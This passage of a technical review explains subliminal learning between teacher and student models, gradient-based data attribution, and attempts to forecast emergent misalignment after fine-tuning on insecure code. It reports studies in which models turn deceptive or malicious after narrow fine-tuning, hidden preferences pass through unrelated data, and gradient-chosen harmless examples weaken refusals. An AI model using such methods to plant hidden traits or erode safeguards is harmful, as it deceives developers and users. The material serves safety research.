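Cloud and colleagues also built a toy version, in which a network learns to recognize handwritten digits without training on any. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher on labeled digits and excluded the three extra outputs from the loss. Those outputs still changed because they use the same hidden layers as the digit outputs.

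A student with the same random starting weights then learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This training takes about 300 steps with Adam, while the theorem covers one step with SGD. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training, one for imitating the extra outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and its small effect evidently accumulates.

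To test whether the similarity between the imitation gradient and the digit gradient causes the transfer, they removed the component the two shared whenever the similarity was positive. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the similarity causes the transfer, but the test somewhat exaggerates the effect because it left the gradient unchanged on steps where the similarity was negative, and those steps made the student worse at digits.

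The theorem also assumes that the teacher has moved only a little from the starting point it shares with the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in how far the teacher moves. A teacher that moves further gives the student a clearer signal, but over many steps the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

Madl turned the theorem into a forecast by calculating the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's change:

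$$\text{coverage}=\cos(\Delta_S,\Delta_T)$$

One can compute this before training the student. In the toy network, it predicted the student's accuracy in new trials with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But in pretrained language models, it did not reliably predict preferences for a single word, and on one Qwen model it did no better than chance.

### What the kernel adds

The theorem doesn't explain how many extra outputs the student needs or why noise is good training data. Li and colleagues address both questions by applying the one-step influence decomposition to the teacher and the student in turn.

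Let $g(x)$ be the features that the shared layers compute. The digit scores are $W_zg(x)$ and the extra outputs are $W_hg(x)$. Let $K_g$ be the kernel of the features. Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit $x_o$, and the student takes one step to imitate it on a noise image $x_u$. The student's digit scores then change by approximately

$$\Delta z(x_o)=-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top\nabla\ell,\qquad M=W_z\,K_g(x_o,x_u)\,W_h^\top$$

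where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the digit scores. The matrix $MM^\top$ is positive semi-definite, which means that

$$\nabla\ell^\top MM^\top\,\nabla\ell=\|M^\top\nabla\ell\|^2\ge0$$

To first order, the student's loss on that digit therefore cannot rise, even though the student is never given the label. If the two networks start from different weights, the second factor is no longer the transpose of the first, and the loss can rise or fall.

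$M$ has one column for each extra output. A single noise image can therefore move the digit scores in at most as many independent directions as there are extra outputs. Li's group call this a bottleneck. As they increased the number of extra outputs from 1 to 10, accuracy rose sharply and then leveled off, peaking at about 83%. But the limit applies to each noise image separately. Different images give different matrices $M$, so a long training run can cover more directions than a single image can.

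The kernel also has to be well above zero for anything to transfer. Li and colleagues argue that noise works well because it excites every part of the network a little, and so overlaps with any digit. In their experiments, the student did learn more from noise than from real digit images, and it learned little or nothing from images of a single constant value. The argument is less convincing for real digits, because they resemble one another and the kernel between them should therefore be large. Perhaps the variety of the inputs matters more than their overlap with the task.

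All three results were known before this analysis, so it explains them after the fact. Further controls fit the formula. Freezing the shared layers left the student at chance accuracy, while training only those layers gave 73%, close to the 75% from training everything.

Li's group measured the alignment of the updates only in the digit network, but they also tested two consequences of the theory on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, the student matched only some of the 3,584 numbers in the teacher's hidden state. It named cats in about 6% of answers after matching one number, 50 to 63% after matching two to five, and about 88% after matching 500. Matching fewer numbers transferred less of the trait, as the theory predicts, but two were enough for the student to name cats in at least half of its answers.

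The other test varied the prompts that the teacher answered. The student named cats in 90.8% of answers when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were random gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. The low result for medical questions fits the theory. But gibberish is presumably more varied than numbers, so under the theory it should have worked at least as well.

### Does the student need the same starting weights?

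Most of the early evidence suggested that transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In Li and colleagues' digit network, a student with different starting weights performed no better than chance. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%.

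In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose that a preference affects the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, which only a model with the same weights can decode. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a 2-billion-weight Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. If meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, carried the preference, the noise should have weakened transfer. They conclude that transfer requires a shared initialization, but in this experiment they did not test teachers and students with different initializations.

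In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They did thousands of runs with varied settings and counted those in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs beating every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
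|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
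| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely have produced more than about 6% in any row, so transfer does not require a shared initialization. This contradicts the inference that the theorem's condition was necessary, but not the theorem itself, which showed only that the condition was sufficient.

In the theorem, "initialization" means the weights at the start of fine-tuning, not pretraining. Two Pythia models that began pretraining with the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order have different weights by the start of fine-tuning, so the theorem covers only the same-model rows. In OLMo, pairs that shared only their weights at the start of pretraining did no better than pairs that shared nothing, and pairs that shared their pretraining text did slightly better.

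Most of the gains between different models are small, and the medians leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Earlier experiments on a few pairs of models could easily have missed such effects.

Transfer between different models was more consistent when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher transmitted more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. This channel is less hidden, though, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even though the training text never mentions bears. Tang and colleagues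 tested a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. When they removed animal names from the loss in that variant, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

Madl explains how a preference can pass between models even when the loss leaves out its name. Related words have similar output vectors in different models, so a student that learns to favor the neighbors of a missing word will favor the missing word too. Students trained with one name left out of the loss gave that name an average probability of 0.40. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbors stopped the transfer, while random edits of the same size did not. In the small network above, this would be like pretraining giving every model a negative $q$.

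Identical starting weights are also not enough for a noticeable effect. Tang's group tested teacher-student pairs made from the same checkpoint, using many checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining. At early checkpoints, teachers showed an almost perfect preference for the target animal but passed on little of it. Transfer rose sharply late in pretraining. The theorem does not specify the size of the effect, so it is compatible with this result but does not explain it.

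### Steering vectors and what they leave out

In most experiments on language models, the teacher is the original model with a system prompt. Its weights are unchanged, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. They found that the system prompt acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Adding a fixed vector is the same as changing a constant term in the network, so the prompted teacher is closer to the teacher in the theorem.

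Two interventions support this account. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even with the system prompt in place. Resetting the student's activations along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its new preference. Across 16 animals, each vector's effect on the original model also helped predict the student's final preference, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred.

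A single vector cannot account for everything that transfers, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that no pretraining text could contain. Its student was trained on word lists and answers to unrelated requests, and the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in those outputs. A steering vector optimized directly on the task explained 39%. But on inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the student still explained 29% and the vector only 11%.

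Hadley and Gultepe found changes resembling a steering vector in students of steered teachers but not in students of prompted ones. This seems to contradict the results of Blank's group, but the two groups used different models and vectors. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector derived from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the shift caused by a system prompt about loving cats. They also failed to train a steering vector on numbers from a prompted teacher, which is harder to reconcile with the results of Blank's group.

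### Optimizers and adapters

The guarantee in the theorem fails if the student uses SignGD. Suppose the teacher's change is (1, −1, −1) and the gradient of an extra output is (3, 1, 1). The teacher's extra output rises by 1. To match it, an SGD student moves along (3, 1, 1), which has a positive inner product with the teacher's change. A SignGD student moves along (1, 1, 1) instead, and the inner product is −1. Adam behaves much like SignGD early in training, so it might make subliminal learning less reliable.

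Blank and colleagues observed the opposite on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The preference transferred when they trained a LoRA with Adam, but not under full fine-tuning or plain SGD, which are closer to the theorem's conditions. SGD failed to transfer it even though it fitted the numbers about equally well. They suggest that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate the SGD updates and obscure the weak signal, while Adam scales down the updates to those weights.

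Nief and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The share of answers naming wolves was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% in the original model. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

That conclusion is too strong. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a 160-million-weight Pythia model using full fine-tuning with plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA or Adam in general. The two sets of experiments differ in model size, the use of instruction tuning and how the researchers gave the teacher its preference, so models with billions of weights may still need LoRA and Adam in practice. Blank's group could not reproduce another group's success with SGD, even using that group's settings. A wide search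 over learning rates for full fine-tuning on one of the larger models would be the most useful next test.

Adam also complicates what happens after the first step, because its running averages retain past gradients. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 500-million-weight Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model biased toward owls, then switched to other data. Copying only Adam's running average of the gradients into a matching unbiased run didn't change that model's outputs at first, but they began to differ during later training, even though the data no longer came from the biased teacher.

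The later data also determined the direction of the effect. Xu constructed three sets of later data to follow the same biased start. One lowered the model's score for owls by 0.658 log units relative to an unbiased run, another raised it by the same amount, and the third left it almost unchanged. A student whose first step is toward the teacher therefore may not end up with the teacher's preference.

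### Learning from samples instead of probabilities

In the theorem, the student learns from the teacher's full outputs, which for a language model are the probabilities of every possible next token. In the original number experiment, the student learns only from the tokens sampled from those probabilities.

On average, this makes no difference to the gradient. As before, the cross-entropy gradient for a sampled token $y$ is the student's probabilities $\pi$ minus a vector $e_y$ that marks the token. Averaging over samples from the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$ gives

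$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[\pi-e_y]=\pi-\pi_T$$

which is the gradient for matching the full probabilities. The proof then carries over with small changes, but each step is much noisier. If a preference for owls raises the probability of the digit 7 from 50% to 52%, it takes about 2,500 samples for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The probabilities themselves would reveal it at once.

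Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace hidden transfer to *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. They found that these make up about 5 to 18% of the data, and that leaving them out of the loss mostly prevents transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a similar result for a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Leaving out the divergence tokens cut that transfer to a quarter of its original size in Qwen2.5-7B.

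Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. The averaging argument does not cover this result, but divergence tokens also help explain it. Text generated this way does not follow the teacher's probabilities, so a small change in preference affects the text only where it changes which token is most likely.

In small models, the frequency of each number in the teacher's lists can be enough to transfer a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, which removed all order and context. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers largely eliminated the transfer in larger, instruction-tuned models.

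More complicated traits depend much more on the student seeing the teacher's probabilities. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the student that partly learned the random network had trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. An otherwise identical student trained on sampled tokens learned to answer with four numbers, but those numbers explained none of the variance in the network's outputs.

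Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the other prompts. A student trained on sampled tokens needed 4.5 million lists and reached 17.0% at best. Letter counting, which the student could already do a little, improved after training on only 11,000 sampled answers.

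## Forecasting from gradients what a dataset will teach

Before training on a dataset, developers can use the one-step formula behind the neural tangent kernel to estimate how each example will affect the model. These estimates help rank examples by their effect on the loss. A more exact method predicts very well how removing a little of the data would have changed the model. It has been much harder to forecast side effects on questions unlike the training data, such as broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on insecure code.

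### Scoring examples by their gradients

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$. Applied to the loss instead of the output, the one-step formula gives the change in the loss on another example $z'$ after a step of SGD on $z$:

$$\Delta\ell(z')\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z')\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

For a network with one output, this inner product is the kernel between the two inputs multiplied by the derivative of each example's loss with respect to the output. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the inner product is 5, and a step on $z$ with a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the loss on $z'$ by about 0.05. Adding up these changes over every step that uses $z$ gives an estimate of how much $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ over the whole training run.

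Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this estimate to choose instruction data. Given a few examples of a target task, their method scores about 270,000 training examples and keeps the top 5%. The score is

$$\sum_i\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after epoch $i$, $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch and $\Gamma$ is the update that Adam would make on $z$. Using $\Gamma$ in place of the gradient corrects for the optimizer, but it makes the calculation circular, because Adam's running averages depend on the data chosen. Xia and colleagues therefore first train the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, and take the weights and averages from that run.

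Cosine similarity corrects for response length. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel. If the token gradients were independent random vectors of equal size, the average over 100 tokens would be only a tenth the size of a single token's gradient. A plain inner product would therefore favor short responses, and in practice it selected much worse data.

To save memory, the method computes gradients only for LoRA weights, which make up less than 2% of Llama-2-7B. It then reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Scoring the whole collection still takes about 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

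| Test | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

The method depends on the preliminary training run. When Xia's group used gradients from the untuned model instead, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2, barely better than the 46.0 from random data and well below the 49.3 from the usual method. They suspect the gradients change a lot early in instruction tuning. The test also changed the formula, because the untuned model has no Adam averages and they had to use plain gradients.

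Wang and colleagues had more success with a kernel computed at the start of LoRA fine-tuning, having found that its direction hardly changes during training. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from a specialized field and 9,000 general examples selected with this kernel raised its average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialized examples alone. Part of the gain came from having more data, because randomly chosen general examples also helped.

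Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested how well the scores predict loss on the target task. They sorted candidate examples into ten groups by their distance from the target task, then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured distance with LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose consistently with distance on all five tasks. Distances based on the model's hidden states or on a separate text encoder predicted the loss poorly.

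Accuracy was harder to predict than loss. It fell with distance on four of the five tasks, but the text encoder's closest group gave better accuracy than the closest LESS group on four tasks, despite a much higher loss. With newer models or another collection of candidates, LESS still predicted loss well but predicted accuracy less consistently. Random selection often caught up as training data increased. The first-order formula thus predicts how groups rank by loss, which it was derived for, but developers usually care about accuracy.

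### Influence functions

A related question is how a finished model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the total gradient is zero. Adding $\varepsilon$ times the loss on example $z$ creates a new gradient, $\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z)$, and the weights move until the curvature of the loss cancels it. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the weights move by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. The loss on a test example $z'$ then changes at the rate

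$$\mathcal I(z',z)=-\nabla\ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

This is the *influence function*, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/N$. Unlike the LESS score, the influence function includes the inverse curvature matrix, which magnifies changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat and the weights can move far.

The formula assumes that training has reached an optimum and that $H$ is invertible. Language models rarely meet either condition, because developers stop fine-tuning early and the loss is not convex in the weights. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, and they approximate the inverse because the exact matrix would have billions of rows. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled such approximations to a model with 52 billion weights.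 Its estimates were competitive with those of slower iterative methods, but both approaches compute the same formula, so comparing them does not test whether the formula predicts the results of retraining.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that several approximations of influence functions performed poorly on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In one test, they undid the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then tried to identify which training example had most influenced each harmful answer. On Llama-2, the influence methods picked a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, slightly less often than random choice would. Picking the example with the most similar hidden state found a harmful one 97.7% of the time.

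The methods matched 98 to 99% of arithmetic test problems to a training problem of the same type, but only 27 to 33% of sentences to another sentence with the same emotion. Guessing among the five emotions would be right about 20% of the time.

These tests assume that the most influential example belongs to the same category as the answer. That is reasonable for the harmful examples as a group, since training on the harmless ones alone left the model safe, but it may not hold for each answer. Comparing hidden states may only identify text related to the answer. Removing examples and retraining the model would test their influence more directly.

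Li, Zhao and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures, including errors in approximating $H^{-1}$ and training that has not converged. They consider the definition itself the most fundamental problem, because a change in the weights may be a poor indicator of a change in behavior.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, kept the idea of a first-order estimate but computed the derivative exactly. They give each training example a weight $w_i$, which multiplies its loss, and let $f(w)$ be the final model's loss on a test example. Ordinary training has every $w_i=1$, and removing an example sets its weight to zero. Their prediction is

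$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla f(\mathbf 1)\cdot(w-\mathbf 1)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The gradient, called a *metagradient*, runs back through every step of training, including Adam's running averages.

For gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, we can write out how the final weights depend on $w_i$:

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_i}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

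Here $H_t$ is the curvature matrix of the total loss at step $t$. Each term is example $i$'s contribution to the update at one step, carried through all the later steps, which can shrink or amplify it. The two older methods both approximate this derivative. Dropping the brackets leaves the sum of gradients on which LESS is based. Holding the gradient and curvature fixed at an optimum and letting the number of steps go to infinity turns the sum into $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, which gives the influence function.

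The exact derivative predicted losses far better than earlier methods did. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. For a small image network, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instruction data, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions also had the right scale, so they could be used to estimate the losses themselves as well as to rank them.

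This result helps identify which approximation caused the errors. MAGIC is still linear in the data, because it predicts the effect of removing two examples by adding their separate effects. But it does not treat the network as linear in its weights, since it uses the actual gradient and curvature at every step. For small random removals, linearity in the data was evidently accurate enough, and the errors came from shortcuts in computing the derivative. These shortcuts include compressed gradients, approximate curvature and fixed weights, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The result also casts doubt on the idea that the definition of influence is the problem, at least for predicting a loss.

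Some of the difference arises because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the order of the data and all other random choices, which makes a perfect prediction possible in principle, while earlier methods aim to predict the average over many random runs. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to modify them and computes metagradients for models with up to 2 billion weights.

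Even if a model is linear in its weights, it may not respond linearly to large changes in its training data. Suppose a model has one weight, outputs that weight, and learns the average of $N$ target values. If we remove a fraction $p$ of the targets, the influence function predicts only $1-p$ times the true change. The prediction is 1% too small when we remove 1% of the data and 50% too small when we remove half.

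Forecasting the effect of a new dataset is an even larger change, because every new example goes from weight zero to weight one. With every weight at zero, SGD never moves the model, the curvature terms vanish, and the exact derivative reduces to $-\eta T\nabla\ell_i(\theta_0)$. This is the simple estimate from pretrained gradients, the kind that barely beat random selection in LESS's tests. MAGIC's accuracy therefore does not carry over to forecasts made before training, because MAGIC has to differentiate a completed run.

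The computation required is another limit. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data, but only for one measured quantity. A developer interested in a thousand test questions would need a thousand metagradients, so the paper explores ways to recover many of them together.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

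Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws the user hadn't asked for gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. This surprising effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that did not produce the effect. One replaced the insecure code with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but presented it as for educational purposes. The second shows that learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause the effect, and that the apparent reason for writing it matters.

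The effect also varies by prompt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and had another model rate the harmlessness of its answers from 0 to 100 before and after. The average score fell from 100 to 83 when a user said they felt bored and from 97 to 80 when a user wanted to make money quickly, but only from 100 to 99 on a question about gender roles.

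Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in smaller models later in 2025, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The theoretical accounts of it came afterward.

In one of these accounts, Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. A linear model with two features shows how this could happen. Suppose the first feature represents general harmful intent, the second represents code, and an insecure-code example has features (3, 1). Training has to raise the output on this example by 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weight change that does so, which is (0.3, 0.1). The output on an unrelated question with features (3, 0) then rises by 0.9, although the training data included no such questions. A narrow solution, (0, 1), also fits the training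 data perfectly but requires a weight change about three times as large.

Soligo and colleagues tested the idea by comparing general and narrow solutions in real models. Models can learn the narrow solution if training also penalizes changes in their answers outside the training topic. The general solution reached a lower loss and was more stable. They also found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge toward a shared linear direction for misalignment. These results support the account, though the account explains an effect that was already known.

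Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many schedules, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well but stay better behaved elsewhere. In each pair of runs where the better-behaved run also had the lower training loss, harmlessness on 320 harm-related questions differed by at most 2.1 points. This fits the idea that training does not easily find a narrow solution, but changing the schedule is a weak way to search for one.

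### Was the effect visible in the gradients?

In the two-feature model, a developer could have predicted before any training that the code example would affect the unrelated question, because the inner product of their gradients, (3, 1) and (3, 0), is 9. If real models worked the same way, the original model's gradients on insecure code should already point toward harmful answers, and its gradients on secure code should do so less.

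Reddy and colleagues tested this. They collected harmful answers that two models fine-tuned on insecure code gave to non-coding questions. They measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples aligned with the gradients of those answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example aligns more closely than a random secure one, so 0.5 means no difference.

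| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The results after fine-tuning are attributions, connecting a known effect to its source in a model that already misbehaves. Only the results before fine-tuning bear on forecasting, and they are close to chance. For Mistral, secure code appears slightly more harmful than insecure code. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection emerges only after the model has become misaligned. If so, a linearized model would miss the effect, because it keeps the original gradients throughout training.

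The failure is not conclusive. The probability measures how well single examples can be told apart, while fine-tuning adds up the small effects of thousands of them. With 12,000 examples, even Qwen's 0.552 is well beyond what chance would produce, and a slight but consistent tendency could have a large total effect. The method also uses only the last four blocks of the network and compresses the gradients heavily. In smaller untuned Qwen models, the probability rose with size, from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, before falling at 32 billion.

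The attributions have problems too. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the data against harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the result fell to 0.247, so secure code looked much more harmful than insecure code. A model trained on the insecure examples may also treat them differently for reasons unrelated to harm. Comparing the examples with harmless answers from the same model would help rule this out.

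Gradients better predicted a simpler effect, in which ordinary fine-tuning data weakens a model's refusals. Luxi He and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the success rate of attacks above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to clean Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They used gradients from a small untuned Qwen model to remove the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers, then trained other models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack, which adds an optimized string to a harmful request, succeeded against these models.

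| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

These are forecasts because the scores were computed before the models were trained. The scores also carried over to other model families, but they predict only the direction of an effect. In the Llama model, removing 40% of the data brought the success rate back up to 39%, and the gradient score did not indicate when to stop removing data.

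### Forecasts from hidden states

Hidden states take less computation to obtain than gradients because they require no backward pass. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used them to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. They recorded the original model's hidden state on each question, measured its strength along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from those measurements. On questions left out of the fit, the formula explained 22 to 52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. When the scores were shuffled as a check, the formula explained none of the variation.

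The formula uses hidden states from the original model, but fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned one. A developer would have to train the model first, so this is not a full forecast. The formula may also partly detect which questions tend to produce harmful answers from any poorly behaved model. A stronger test would be to fit the formula on a model trained on one dataset and apply it to a model trained on another.

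Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast a dataset's effects without fine-tuning. Their method averages the original model's hidden states over the training data, multiplies the average by a constant, and adds it to the hidden states while the model answers test questions. They use the resulting shift in its answers as the forecast. Four of the datasets carry hidden preferences, as in subliminal learning, and the others contain ordinary instructions or code. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that name the preferred item or are unsafe.

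| Dataset | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Preference for New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Preference for the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Instructions that mention safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions that do not | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
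| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but only about a seventh of the actual rise, and the forecast for New York has the wrong direction. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the preferences, so the method finds something that is hard to see in the text.

On the four safety datasets, the forecasts are off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. The method also barely distinguishes secure from insecure code, and in this experiment secure code did slightly more damage. For the instructions that mention safety, subtracting the average hidden state made the model's answers about as unsafe as adding it did. This suggests that some of the predicted harm comes from disturbing the model, regardless of what the data contain.

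Another difficulty is choosing the constant that multiplies the average. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model cannot know which value gives the best forecast. Theory also gives reason to expect poor forecasts, because in a single linear layer, a step of SGD shifts the output along the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, not along the training example's hidden state. The average hidden state represents what the data are about, but not how the model's answers need to change.

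The most accurate forecasts concern factual knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took questions that a model could already answer correctly, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on the others. A model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, since both are in Europe.

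Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear classifier to read the original answer from the model's hidden state for each place, and measured its accuracy on places it had not seen. They repeated this for 70 kinds of fact in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new places was between 0.87 and 0.92. The original model's recall of the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After controlling for recall, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names are, the correlation for the classifier's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82.

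The classifier is in effect a simplified model of fine-tuning in which the features stay fixed and only an output layer learns. Renaming the answers doesn't affect such a layer, so its accuracy is the same whether the answers are continents or animals such as crabs and zebras. It uses no results from the fine-tuned model, and Mehri and Schütze fixed its settings in advance. It also predicts some of the mistakes. The classifier's three most likely answers included the wrong answer in 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled.

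Even when the correlation is high, the fine-tuned model could be consistently more or less accurate than the classifier. Performance on this task is also much easier to forecast than emergent misalignment, because the developer knows the question and the possible answers in advance.
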